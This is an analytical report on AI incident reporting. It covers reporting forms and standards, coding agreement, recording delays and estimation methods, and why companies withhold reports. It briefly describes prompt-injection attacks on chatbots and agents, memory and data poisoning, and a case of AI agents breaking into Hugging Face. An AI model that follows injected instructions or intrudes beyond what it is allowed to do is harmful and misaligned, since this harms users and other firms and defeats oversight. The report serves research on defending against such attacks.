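| System and vulnerability | Type of model | A chatbot, so presumably a language model |
| | Exact version; full specification | **Both missing** |
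| | Intended use | Customer support, including account recovery |
| | Origin of data, parameters and code | **All three missing** |
| | Hardware | **Missing**, but probably irrelevant |
| | System prompt | **Missing** |
| | Method of attack | Text requests to link a new email address to an account |
| | Did it target only the model? | Apparently not; Meta blames separate code that failed to check the address |
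| Incident | Physical setting? | No |
| | Stage of the system's life | In operation |
| | Actual use | Taking over other people's accounts |
| | Access | Attackers could chat with the assistant; **other access missing** |
| | Defences | Two-factor authentication protected some accounts; **the chatbot's own safeguards missing** |
| | Fail-safe measures | **Missing** |
| | Deliberate? | Yes |
| Implications | Rules broken | **Missing** |
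| | Harm | Meta notified at least 20,225 people; attackers defaced some accounts and offered others for sale |
| | Effect on security | Loss of confidentiality and integrity, by inference |
| | Risk to other systems | **Missing** |

Seven of the eleven questions about the system and its vulnerability have no answer. If Meta's explanation is right, the model version hardly matters here, because the fault was in ordinary code. But a company that wants its own chatbot to reset passwords can't tell from the record whether a different model or system prompt would have stopped the attack. In a data poisoning case, the origin of the data might be the only link between the victims.

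Even when fully completed, the form records the date of the incident but not the date on which the company detected or reported it. It also omits the method of discovery, one of the categories that *FLARE-AI* uses to compare reporting forms. The European Commission's template has separate dates for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

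### How far coders agree

Two of the form's designers tried it on 16 incidents and revised the questions. Three of them then used the new version to tag five incidents from existing databases. Because they could choose their own tags, Bieringer and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index:

J = tags that the coders share / all the different tags they used

For example, one coder tags an incident "chatbot", "prompt injection", "email", "in operation", "data leak" and "confidentiality". Another uses the first five tags but replaces "confidentiality" with "financial loss". They share five of seven different tags, so J = 5/7 ≈ 0.71. This is also the mean for the five incidents, whose scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The agreement is better than 0.71 may suggest, since five of each coder's six tags (83%) match the other's.

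The test covered only five incidents, though, and the coders had helped to write the form. Employees filling it in for the first time would probably agree less. The coders disagreed most about harm, and two of them had much less experience with that subject than the third. They also disagreed about whether an attack would work on other systems. This may be what other companies most need to know, but there is no standard procedure for assessing it.

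ChatGPT did worse, with an agreement of about 0.55 with the human coders on AIID incidents. Two coders would get roughly the same score if each used seven tags and five matched (5/9 ≈ 0.56). Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only assist human coders, and preferred to fill in fields automatically from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models.

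### Higher scores for Claude

*Whose Risks Count?* reports much better results for automated coding. On 100 incidents, Claude Opus 5.5 reached an agreement of 0.92 with a human coder. This figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two coders agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 25% by chance, then κ = 0.69/0.75 = 0.92.

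The scores of 0.55 and 0.92 are on different scales, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and the Jaccard index does not, so the higher score is not evidence that automated coding has improved. Kappa in its usual form also needs a fixed set of options, which coders who invent their own tags don't have.

Claude's task was also more tightly defined. It chose labels from fixed lists, such as a list of 24 types of risk, and followed written rules for borderline cases. One rule was to classify an attack on an AI system as an attack even if personal data leaked as a result. Claude had to support each label with an exact quotation and could answer "unknown" when the sources didn't give the answer.

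The categories are also much broader than the questions on the form. One type covers attacks on AI systems, so two coders who choose it agree perfectly even if one thinks the attacker poisoned the training data and the other thinks the attacker hid instructions in an email. The score of 0.92 is therefore good evidence that Claude can sort incidents by broad type, but weak evidence that it can identify the method of attack.

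Some of the difference probably reflects better models. Bieringer and colleagues don't name the version of ChatGPT they tested, apparently around early 2025. A current model would probably do better on the same form, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out by how much.

Claude's consistency also varied by question. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, its agreement with Opus was 0.88–0.90 on the type of risk but only 0.66–0.84 on who had deployed the system. Two models from the same developer may also agree because they make the same mistakes. If no source gives the version of the AI model involved in an incident, even the best coder can only record it as "unknown".

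### Duplicate records

An analyst who combines several databases has to find the records that describe the same event. *Whose Risks Count?* did this for the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM in five steps:

1. Join records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. Use a language model to screen the remaining AIM entries, and drop those that report no actual harm or in which AI played no part.
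3. Group records dated within 45 days of each other whose titles and summaries use similar words.
4. Ask the model which records in each group describe the same incident.
5. Compare similar pairs of human-edited records separately, with two further runs to check each pair that the model judged to be the same.

The model had to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because merging records of two different incidents would remove one from the count. The resulting total of 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from AIM, may therefore still include some duplicates from missed matches.

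Wrong dates make matching harder. The AIID's two records of the "Jewish baby strollers" images are dated about three years apart, so the 45-day rule would not group them. The separate comparison of human-edited records has no stated date limit and might still match them.

Conversely, separate attacks may look almost identical in news reports, such as when two people use the same trick on the same company's chatbot in one week. The AIID's editors can treat the second case as a variant of the first only if the causes are the same, and they often don't know the causes. Paeth and colleagues describe separate accidents involving the same models of self-driving car, where reports often lacked the technical details needed to tell the failures apart.

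### Details that companies won't share

Early readers of Bieringer and colleagues' reporting form called it bureaucratic. They objected that reporters wouldn't know the answers to some questions and that companies wouldn't want to share the answers to others with outsiders. The designers replied that companies could leave out any question and that reporters could remain anonymous.

Optional questions make the form easier to use but the results harder to compare. Suppose 100 companies each answer 15 of the 30 questions, chosen at random. Only about 11 would report all three of the model's version, the attacker's access and the defences in place. In practice, companies would probably omit the same sensitive questions, so the number could be even lower. Bieringer and colleagues say it is still an open question which fields should be compulsory.

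The form includes the system prompt and a list of defences with their settings, which would help an attacker repeat the attack as much as they would help a researcher reproduce it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody might even attack a company to force it to file a report that reveals its secrets. They recommend deciding separately what a company should record and what it should disclose, with different levels of detail for the public, for people who need to reproduce the attack and for courts.

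For standardised reports, they favour categories over written accounts. Each category should be broad enough to contain many reports, because an unusual combination of answers could identify the company. They acknowledge that rare combinations might disappear from the published data as a result. This would affect reports of new attacks most. The first report of a new method is alone in its category, so a rule that hides small categories would hide it until several more companies had been attacked the same way.

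### Agents and new kinds of attack

The form doesn't cover AI agents. An incident with a simple chatbot may consist of one message and one reply, while an agent might read an email, save a note, use several tools and pass the task to another agent before anything goes wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to draw up a preliminary list of 17 kinds of information to record about incidents involving agents. The list includes the data the agent read and wrote, the tools it used, its permissions and the messages it exchanged with other agents.

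The list separates what an agent was able to do from what it did. For example, a company may have allowed its agent to act alone, even though an employee pressed "approve" in the incident being reported. The list also covers the full chain of delegation. For the Morse-code transfer from the Grok-linked wallet, this would have shown that the order to Bankrbot came from a stranger through Grok.

Adding 17 items to a form that people already find bureaucratic would be unpopular, so software would probably have to fill in most of them from logs, which a compromised agent might alter. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) makes its fields on how an agent failed compulsory but marks those without evidence as missing, so analysts can at least distinguish an unknown answer from a "no".

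New attack methods also make fixed lists of incident categories out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that a scheme based on the technology in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But revising the categories makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

If a database split its "prompt injection" category in July into attacks through documents and attacks between agents, it might show no attacks between agents in June and 20 in July. A chart would then show a sudden increase, even if such attacks had been happening for a year. Editors could correct this by reclassifying the older records, but only if those records include a description of how each attack worked.

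Bieringer and colleagues let reporters enter any method, technique or tool rather than choose from a fixed list, so a new attack can be recorded immediately. But one person may call an attack "prompt injection", another may use a MITRE code for it and a third may invent a name, and someone will have to reconcile these labels before counting the incidents. A report could include both a standard code, with the version of the list it came from, and a short description of what the attacker did, so that editors could assign a better code later.

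### The ETSI and OECD formats

Bieringer and colleagues say that their form has become the basis for a reporting standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. So far this is hard to see in the two parts that ETSI published in March 2026. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines a way for organisations to tell each other where they keep incident records and how to reach them. It also recognises that safety and security specialists need different information.

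ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a general incident record, based mainly on the OECD's common reporting framework. Bieringer and colleagues' questions would fit naturally in a planned third part, the "Security Container", which ETSI has apparently not yet published.

The general record has 30 fields, of which eight are compulsory: the format's version number, a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the product's version, any link to the training data or the model, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. The record has no dedicated fields for the method of attack, the attacker's access or the defences. A company could therefore submit a valid record of a prompt injection without giving the date, naming the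 model or identifying the attack as a prompt injection.

The submitter's details include a name, a physical address and an email address, which would discourage anonymous reports. The standard also contains some errors that are easy to correct. Its list of severity levels includes "incident" twice, and in the machine-readable version, the field for supporting material has the description that belongs to the field for the system's developer. A programmer who followed that description would put the wrong information in a compulsory field.

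The OECD's framework is also being developed into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. A presentation published by NIST describes a working draft that sets out the "minimally sufficient" data for describing an incident. According to *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the UK's standards body, BSI, the standard is meant for organisations of every kind and covers incidents "that have occurred". That wording may exclude near misses, including attacks that a company's defences stopped.

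More companies would file reports in a short common format, and authorities in different countries could at least combine the basic facts. The European Commission has said that it aims to align its approach to reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems with the OECD's framework.

The forms still differ in their details. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission asks for serial numbers and software versions, while the OECD puts more weight on how people were using the system and how independently it acted. In their comparison, the standard components proposed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, include model cards and dataset documentation. If a company completed all three forms for the same attack, an analyst could struggle to match the records.

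*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's own site, warns that the common framework lacks information for handling cybersecurity problems and that this could keep the security community from adopting it. Specialists may then continue to use separate formats for the attacks they understand best, while the common framework collects mostly reports of accidents and misuse.

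## Measuring the delay between a new attack and its record

A complete report is of little use as a warning if it arrives long after the attack. The technique-to-case delay runs from a technique's public demonstration to its first real case, and the recording delay runs from an incident to its entry in a database. One can be short while the other is long. For prompt injection, the technique-to-case delay was about a week, because people were misusing a Twitter bot within days of the public demonstration in September 2022. But after the Cline compromise, which began with a prompt injection, the recording delay in the AI Incident Database (AIID) was more than five months. Researchers showed in 2023 that poisoning web-scale training datasets was practical, but the public record still appears to contain no real case, so the technique-to-case delay for that attack hasn't ended.

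### Techniques with no recorded case

The technique-to-case delay is the time between a technique's first demonstration and its first recorded use. Averaging it across a list of techniques gives too low a figure, because the average leaves out every technique that has no recorded use, and those have the longest delays.

Suppose researchers demonstrated ten techniques three years ago. In this invented example, four have since appeared in real attacks, after 1, 3, 6 and 14 months, and six have not. The average for those four is six months, which understates the typical delay. The median for all ten is more than three years, because most have gone 36 months without a case. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They keep those patients in the calculation and record their survival time as "at least this long".

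Both dates are also uncertain. An attacker may use a method before any researcher publishes it, so the true delay may be negative. The first recorded use is only the first that somebody noticed and wrote down. A measured delay of three years could mean that attackers waited three years, or that they started at once and their early attacks went unrecorded.

### MITRE's maturity labels

MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques against AI, now separates techniques that researchers have shown from those that attackers have used. In September 2025 MITRE added a "technique maturity" field to the catalogue's data file, with three possible values:

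- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red team exercise, in which testers play the part of attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized** means that a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

By these definitions, the poisoning of image datasets through lapsed web domains would count as feasible, since the researchers tested it only on a private copy. EchoLeak, which worked on Microsoft's Copilot but had no known victim, would count as demonstrated. The prompt injection against Cline would count as realized.

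The September 2025 release contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and by May 2026 the total had grown from 112 to about 170. MITRE's notes on the September release don't break the total down by label, and MITRE doesn't appear to have published a breakdown elsewhere. Anyone can count the entries under each label from the data file, and the website can filter by label, but the result would be easy to misread.

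Suppose that 40 of the 112 entries (36%) were marked as realized in September 2025. If all the entries MITRE added by May came from research, the share would have dropped to 24% even though attackers hadn't abandoned any technique. Splitting entries can also change the count. The September release added a separate sub-technique for prompt injections that wait for a trigger. If MITRE divided one realized technique into five realized sub-techniques, the count would rise without any new attack.

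The count would be a reasonable guide to how much of the catalogue rests on real incidents, but not to how common any technique is, because a single incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized". "Feasible" means that MITRE has no evidence of the technique beyond research, so attackers may have used it without MITRE knowing.

The labels also give a level of evidence but no date. An analyst could work out when a label changed, to within about a month, by comparing successive releases, which Cunningham and Dotter report are now monthly. But that would be the date MITRE accepted the evidence, which may be long after the attack.

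The measured delay for a single case could vary widely depending on which dates an analyst picks. The September 2025 release added memory poisoning, a technique for planting false content in an AI agent's memory. On 10 February 2026, four or five months later, Microsoft published its review of companies that were doing this through "Summarize with AI" buttons. The actual delay between technique and case could be longer, because someone must have already shown a technique before it can receive even the lowest label. It could also be shorter, because Microsoft had looked at 60 days of links, so some companies may have been using the method since December or earlier.

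### Recording delays for four attacks

The recording delay should be simpler to measure, since it needs only the date of the incident and the date an editor created the record. However, Atherton states that the dates in the AIID's roundups are incident dates, "not the dates the IDs were created", so the roundups can supply only a range for each delay.

The editors created every record in the roundup for May to July 2026 by the end of July. The earliest date they could have created a record is normally the date of the incident. If they number records in order, that earliest date is later for two of the attacks, 17 June for the Morse-code transfer and the end of July for the Cline compromise.

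| Attack | Incident date in the AIID | When the editors created the record | Recording delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition in a Brazilian court (1497) | 13 May 2026 | 13 May–31 July | 0–79 days |
| Takeovers of Instagram accounts (1510) | 31 May 2026 | 31 May–31 July | 0–61 days |
| Morse-code transfer (1556) | 4 May 2026 | 17 June–31 July | 44–88 days |
| Cline compromise (1680) | 17 February 2026 | 31 July–5 December | 164–291 days |

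The median delay for these four attacks is between 22 days (halfway between 0 and 44), if every delay was as short as possible, and about 84 days, if every delay was as long as possible. The individual delays range from possibly a few days to at least 164.

The start date of the Instagram takeovers is disputed, and the choice of date can change the result considerably. With Meta's date of about 17 April, the delay for that case becomes 44–105 days and the median for all four cases becomes 44–97 days.

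The sample is also too small to represent attacks on AI in general, and it probably makes the AIID look faster than it is. Three of the four attacks took place in the spring of 2026 and were in the database by the end of July. That roundup leaves out any attacks from the same weeks that the editors hadn't yet found, which will have longer delays if they are ever recorded.

A larger sample exists for other kinds of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared incident dates with report dates in the AIID. The mean delay was 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, and the median delay was one day for deepfakes after 2021.

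A mean delay isn't directly comparable with a median delay. The researchers modeled the vehicle delays with a log-normal curve, which suits data where most delays are short and a few are extremely long. The curve's first parameter is 2.84, which implies a median of e²·⁸⁴, or about 17 days. A small number of very late reports evidently raised the mean to 170 days, ten times the median.

A median of one day also seems too short for editors working through backlogs. The report dates are therefore presumably those of the news articles, so the median leaves out the time an editor takes to create a record. The study has no separate figure for attacks on AI. Some, such as the public hijacking of a chatbot, would probably be reported as quickly as deepfakes, but a poisoned model might take longer to be reported than anything in either group.

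### Correcting for records that are still on their way

Because some records arrive late, the most recent months in any incident database look quieter than they were. Public-health agencies have the same trouble with cases of disease, and they estimate how many reports are still to come, a method known as nowcasting. For incidents from a given month, the number of records an analyst can expect to see after a time t is:

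R(t) = N × s × F(t)

Here N is the true number of incidents, s is the share that anyone ever records, and F(t) is the share of those records that arrive within time t.

In an invented example, a database at the end of September has 40 records of attacks on AI from June. In earlier years, half of the eventual records had arrived by this stage, so F(t) is 0.5. Dividing 40 by 0.5 gives an estimated total of about 80 records, so about 40 are still to come. Without this correction, an analyst who compared June with a month from two years earlier might see a fall that hadn't happened.

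F(t) depends heavily on the kind of incident. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve for autonomous vehicles in which about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days, 74% within 90 days and 88% within a year. For deepfakes, half arrive within a day. An analyst who used the deepfake figures for attacks on AI would make almost no correction for late reports, and every recent quarter would seem to have fewer attacks than it did.

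Estimates from very recent data are also unstable, because they rest on so few records. If only 5% of records normally arrive in the first week, two records in that week give an estimated total of 40, and three give 60. A single editor could cause that difference by adding one more record.

The correction also assumes that records arrive at the same pace as before. Suppose the database in the example has hired another editor, and 80% of June's records are already in. The eventual total is then 50, well below the estimate of 80. Abraham and colleagues list delays that change over time as a problem for future work. F(t) is also based only on incidents that people have already recorded, so a poisoning case that takes six years to surface can't appear in a curve built from five years of data.

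A fixed window avoids some of this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* uses one to study attacks on ordinary software. It counts a flaw as exploited only if evidence of an attack appeared within a set time after the flaw was published, such as 90 days, and leaves out any flaw that hasn't been public that long. Old and new flaws then have the same amount of time to be counted as exploited.

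Someone studying AI incidents could likewise count only the records that editors created within 90 days of each incident, and end the chart 90 days ago. The months would be comparable as long as the editors kept working at a similar pace. However, the chart would leave out incidents that took longer to record, probably including most data poisoning. The AIID would also have to make its records' creation dates easy to obtain.

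### The share that nobody ever records

In the example, the corrected total of 80 is N × s, the number of attacks that will eventually have a record. We can't calculate N, the total number of attacks, from the database alone because we would also need to know s, the share of attacks that are ever recorded.

| Share ever recorded (s) | True attacks (N) | Records now | Records eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
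| 100% | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 10% | 800 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 16,000 | 40 | 80 |

The database would be identical in all three rows, now and in ten years. Better information about delays wouldn't help tell them apart, because it covers only the records that do arrive.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) treat the number of recorded harms as a lower bound. They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and the range in the table spans a factor of 200. They consider trends somewhat safer than totals because a constant bias affects both periods equally. If s is 10% in both years and the number of records doubles, the number of attacks has doubled too. But a new reporting law, or a spell of press interest in prompt injection, could also double the number of records by doubling s.

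Self-driving cars provide a rare chance to check a news-based record against a compulsory one. California requires companies that test these cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with AIID entries from 2019 to early 2025. The AIID recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22.

The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shifting one series by two months to allow for late reports raised the correlation only to 0.20, which wasn't statistically significant. Late reporting was therefore not the main reason for the mismatch. Many collisions never reached the AIID, some presumably because they were too minor to make the news. No authority keeps a comparable count of attacks on AI.

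### Estimating the total from two databases

With two databases, it is sometimes possible to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Biologists do this with fish. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has tags. If one database has n₁ records, the other has n₂, and m incidents appear in both, then:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

To see why this works, suppose the first database has 40 attacks, the second has 60, and 12 are in both. (These numbers are invented too.) The second database contains 12 of the first one's 40 attacks, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all attacks, then its 60 attacks are 30% of the total, which must be 200.

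The calculation depends on the two databases finding incidents independently, so that being in one doesn't make an attack more likely to be in the other. This isn't true of the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, because both collect news reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. The Brazilian petition and the Morse-code transfer are in both databases because they made the news.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in a year and the press covers 100 of them. Each of two databases records half of those 100, at random, so each has 50 records and about 25 attacks appear in both. The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100, which is a good estimate of the attacks in the news but misses the other 900. Adding a third news-based database would make the estimate look more certain without correcting this error.

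Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If software fails to recognise five of the 25 shared attacks, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 125. The databases also need to use the same definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records. By their count, these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, because a few records described patterns of behaviour instead of single events. A database that split those patterns into individual cases would hardly overlap with the AIID.

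The second source would ideally be independent of the press. Confidential reports from companies might work if somebody could match them with public records, but the overlap might be too small for a stable estimate. Suppose companies confidentially report 40 attacks, the public database has 50, and two are in both. The estimated total would be 1,000 attacks. With three matches it would be 667, and with one it would be 2,000.

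### How long fixes take in ordinary software

Software security has better records of dates than AI incident reporting, because the CVE system and several catalogues of attacks have been collecting them for years. Researchers can use these dates to study whether AI, which is now very good at finding flaws, has changed how quickly companies fix flaws or attackers exploit them.

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured how long vendors took to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. Across 1,417 advisories, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in each year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

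At least by this measure, AI hasn't noticeably shortened the time to fix. That result is better than it sounds, because the number of published CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. There are some signs of faster fixes in particular places. Google's Chrome team took a median of 50 days to fix outside reports from 2020 to 2023, and 36–45 days in 2026. For reports that credited an AI system, it took 16–26 days.

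But the medians include only flaws that vendors fixed, so a flaw that stays open for years is left out until somebody fixes it, much like an attack technique that has no recorded case. Lbath and colleagues report that when AI companies and others sent findings in bulk to outside software maintainers, the maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of them. They note that such low rates predate language models.

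*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* studies a group of large US organisations that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that excels at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave them this access in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Compared with other vendors, these firms became no slower at fixing flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to them. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

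At these firms, the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. But the firms were now finding many more of the flaws themselves, and a company that finds its own flaw may not reserve an identifier until the fix is ready. The interval could therefore have shrunk even if the whole process took as long as before, so the drop doesn't prove that AI speeds up disclosure.

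### How long attacks take in ordinary software

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists a flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing was 2–5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share of flaws listed on or before the day of the record ranged from 24% to 30% a year, with no trend. AI doesn't seem to have shortened the interval.

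Those medians cover only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, set no such limit and combined several catalogues with other evidence. Where the evidence of exploitation came after disclosure, the median gap was 298 days. Most of the difference probably comes from old flaws added to a catalogue long after publication. Someone could therefore argue that attackers are fast or slow by choosing which figure to quote.

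The security company Mandiant uses a third measure, the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack. Lbath and colleagues report that it fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks on average began before the patch. The change is real and worrying, but most of it took place before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't be the main cause.

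*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* finds that after the Glasswing firms gained access to the model, their total disclosures rose by at least two-thirds, but the number of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. This estimate is imprecise, so it rules out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise.

Attackers could still get faster. Mythos Preview has written working exploits for web browsers within hours of being given a public fix. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed date for publishing the details. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may already be using AI in ways the catalogues don't record.

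The catalogue dates are weak evidence of when exploitation began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced 3,756 dates of first exploitation back to their sources. For 2,401 of them, the date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 came from first-hand observation, nearly all by decoy systems set up to attract attackers. CISA's catalogue listed 287 flaws on its first day, 3 November 2021, so anyone who treated listing dates as dates of first exploitation would wrongly conclude that attacks on all 287 began that day.

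They also found that one data collector in their first results had mistakenly recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40% of the exploitation dates. After they corrected this, the number of flaws that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Among flaws fixed after the first evidence of exploitation, the median wait for a fix fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. Further corrections and a week of new data brought that median to 7.6 days, based on only 59 flaws. They found the errors because their software keeps the source of every date.

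Dates in the AIID can be similarly misleading. It gives 1 January 2020, probably a placeholder, as the date of a deepfake scam that cost a man in Somerset £140,000. The editors added the record between May and July 2026, so taking the date literally gives a recording delay of more than six years. In a sample of 100 records, that one entry would add over three weeks to the mean delay and almost nothing to the median.

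CISA's delay of 2–5 days is also much shorter than the 22–84 days for the four AI attacks, but the two catalogues record different things. CISA lists a flaw once, however many victims it has, and needs only one reliable report. The AIID aims to record events, with their victims and consequences, and usually has to wait for a journalist to report them.

The measured delay also depends on who is watching for attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that attackers eventually exploited 2.4% of the flaws in the Glasswing firms' products and 1.6% of those in Chinese firms' products. Among the exploited flaws, the median delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack was zero days for the Glasswing firms and 175 days for the Chinese firms. Many of the Chinese products were routers and cameras, and CISA, which supplies much of the quick evidence, concentrates on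 US government networks. A prompt injection inside a company's own assistant may be even harder for outsiders to see, since often only the company and its suppliers have the logs.

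## Why companies hold back, and proposals for faster reporting

A company that has been attacked usually has the best evidence of the attack, and often has good reasons not to share it. When Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, the plan was for companies and governments to also collect and share incident records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor writes that this shared system has not formed as hoped, and blames the law more than the technology.

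### Reasons for silence

To win damages under US tort law, a plaintiff has to show harm, which is what an incident record describes. Once a lawsuit starts, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, a process called discovery. The record most useful to engineers, a frank explanation of what went wrong, would also be the most useful to the plaintiff. McGregor thinks the legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome.

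Other industries have the same problem. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries and found that people and companies often cite fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected reports from legal discovery, though this figure reflects their stated intentions rather than their behavior. Some firms may also deliberately keep fewer records, and they couldn't report the unrecorded incidents later even if the law changed.

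Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, takes the opposite view in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). She argues that companies in court have to show they acted reasonably, and that a company can do so with evidence that it learned from reported incidents and improved its product. But if a company records a weakness and doesn't fix it, the record gives the plaintiff evidence against it.

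Even a modest legal risk can keep a company from reporting an incident, because most of the benefit of a report goes to others. For example, if a report carried a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $10 million, the company that filed it would bear the whole expected cost of $500,000. If 200 other companies each saved $20,000 by learning about the attack, the report would be worth $4 million to them, eight times that cost.

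Publishing the details of an attack can also help other attackers. This is a weaker reason for silence when the company has already fixed the problem, as Microsoft had before it announced EchoLeak, or when attackers are already sharing the method, as the people hijacking Instagram accounts were doing in videos. A company with a poisoned model might need months to retrain it, so it has a better reason to delay publication. It has much less reason to withhold the details from an authority or from other developers that use the same data.

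Fear of losing customers is harder to test, because a company that stays quiet never finds out how many it would have lost. Arnold and Llerena observe that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. If two banks suffer the same attack on their chatbots and only one admits it, customers may move to the other, even though it is no safer. A rule that made both banks report would remove the advantage of staying quiet.

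Trade secrets matter most for data poisoning, since a useful report would include the source of the training data, which developers have been reluctant to share. They do share some information with competitors. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the agreement covers data poisoning and adversarial inputs, and recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The information-sharing pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

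The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't say how many reports members exchanged or whether any concerned poisoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found that the details of how the agreement is used are unclear. Trade secrets therefore seem to better explain why companies share privately than why they wouldn't share at all.

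These motives matter only if someone at the company has noticed the attack. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Independent researchers found some of them first, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). An agent that breaks into another company leaves traces on that company's machines, yet some of the world's best-funded developers missed such break-ins until they had a reason to look. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves far less to find, so companies probably fail to report poisoning more often because they don't know about it than because they fear lawsuits.

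### McGregor's advice

McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Many already keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but don't describe anything as harm. This approach would probably make products safer, but it would add little to the public record, and another company that had trained on the same poisoned data would learn nothing from it.

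McGregor thinks governments should start by collecting data on AI security incidents. Powerful companies will resist a public collection of harms because it looks like evidence for product liability cases. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's power to collect and publish data on dangerous products is still contested. Security data is politically easier to collect because governments have coordinated reports of software flaws for decades and most people accept that this helps everyone. McGregor wants governments to explicitly label the data as covering AI security incidents and to widen the collection once they can handle more. House bill H.R. 9333, which provides for voluntary reporting, would fit this approach.

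The advice suits prompt injection and model theft, where the company usually knows there was an attacker. It suits poisoning less well, because a model that writes insecure code looks like a faulty product until somebody proves tampering, so staff might never think to report it to a security database. The database could avoid this by accepting reports of incidents whose cause is unknown.

### What the proposals would speed up

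Three works contain most of the reforms under discussion. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 GovAI brief makes seven recommendations for the laws on frontier developers. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a system that combines compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. Wei and Heim examine when each option is likely to work, without favouring a single design.

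| Proposal | Delay it would shorten | Use against data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | From detection to a warning for other companies | An engineer could report a suspicion |
| Legal protection | From detection to the first report | Helps only after the company notices |
| Compulsory near-miss reports | From finding a weakness to an official record | Would cover a backdoor that has harmed nobody |
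| Short first notice | From detection to the first report | Large, because proof of poisoning takes time |
| Independent investigation | From the first report to a reliable account of the cause | Could trace the data, once somebody suspects it |
| Preserved logs | From the first report to a reliable account of the cause | Evidence would survive until somebody looks |
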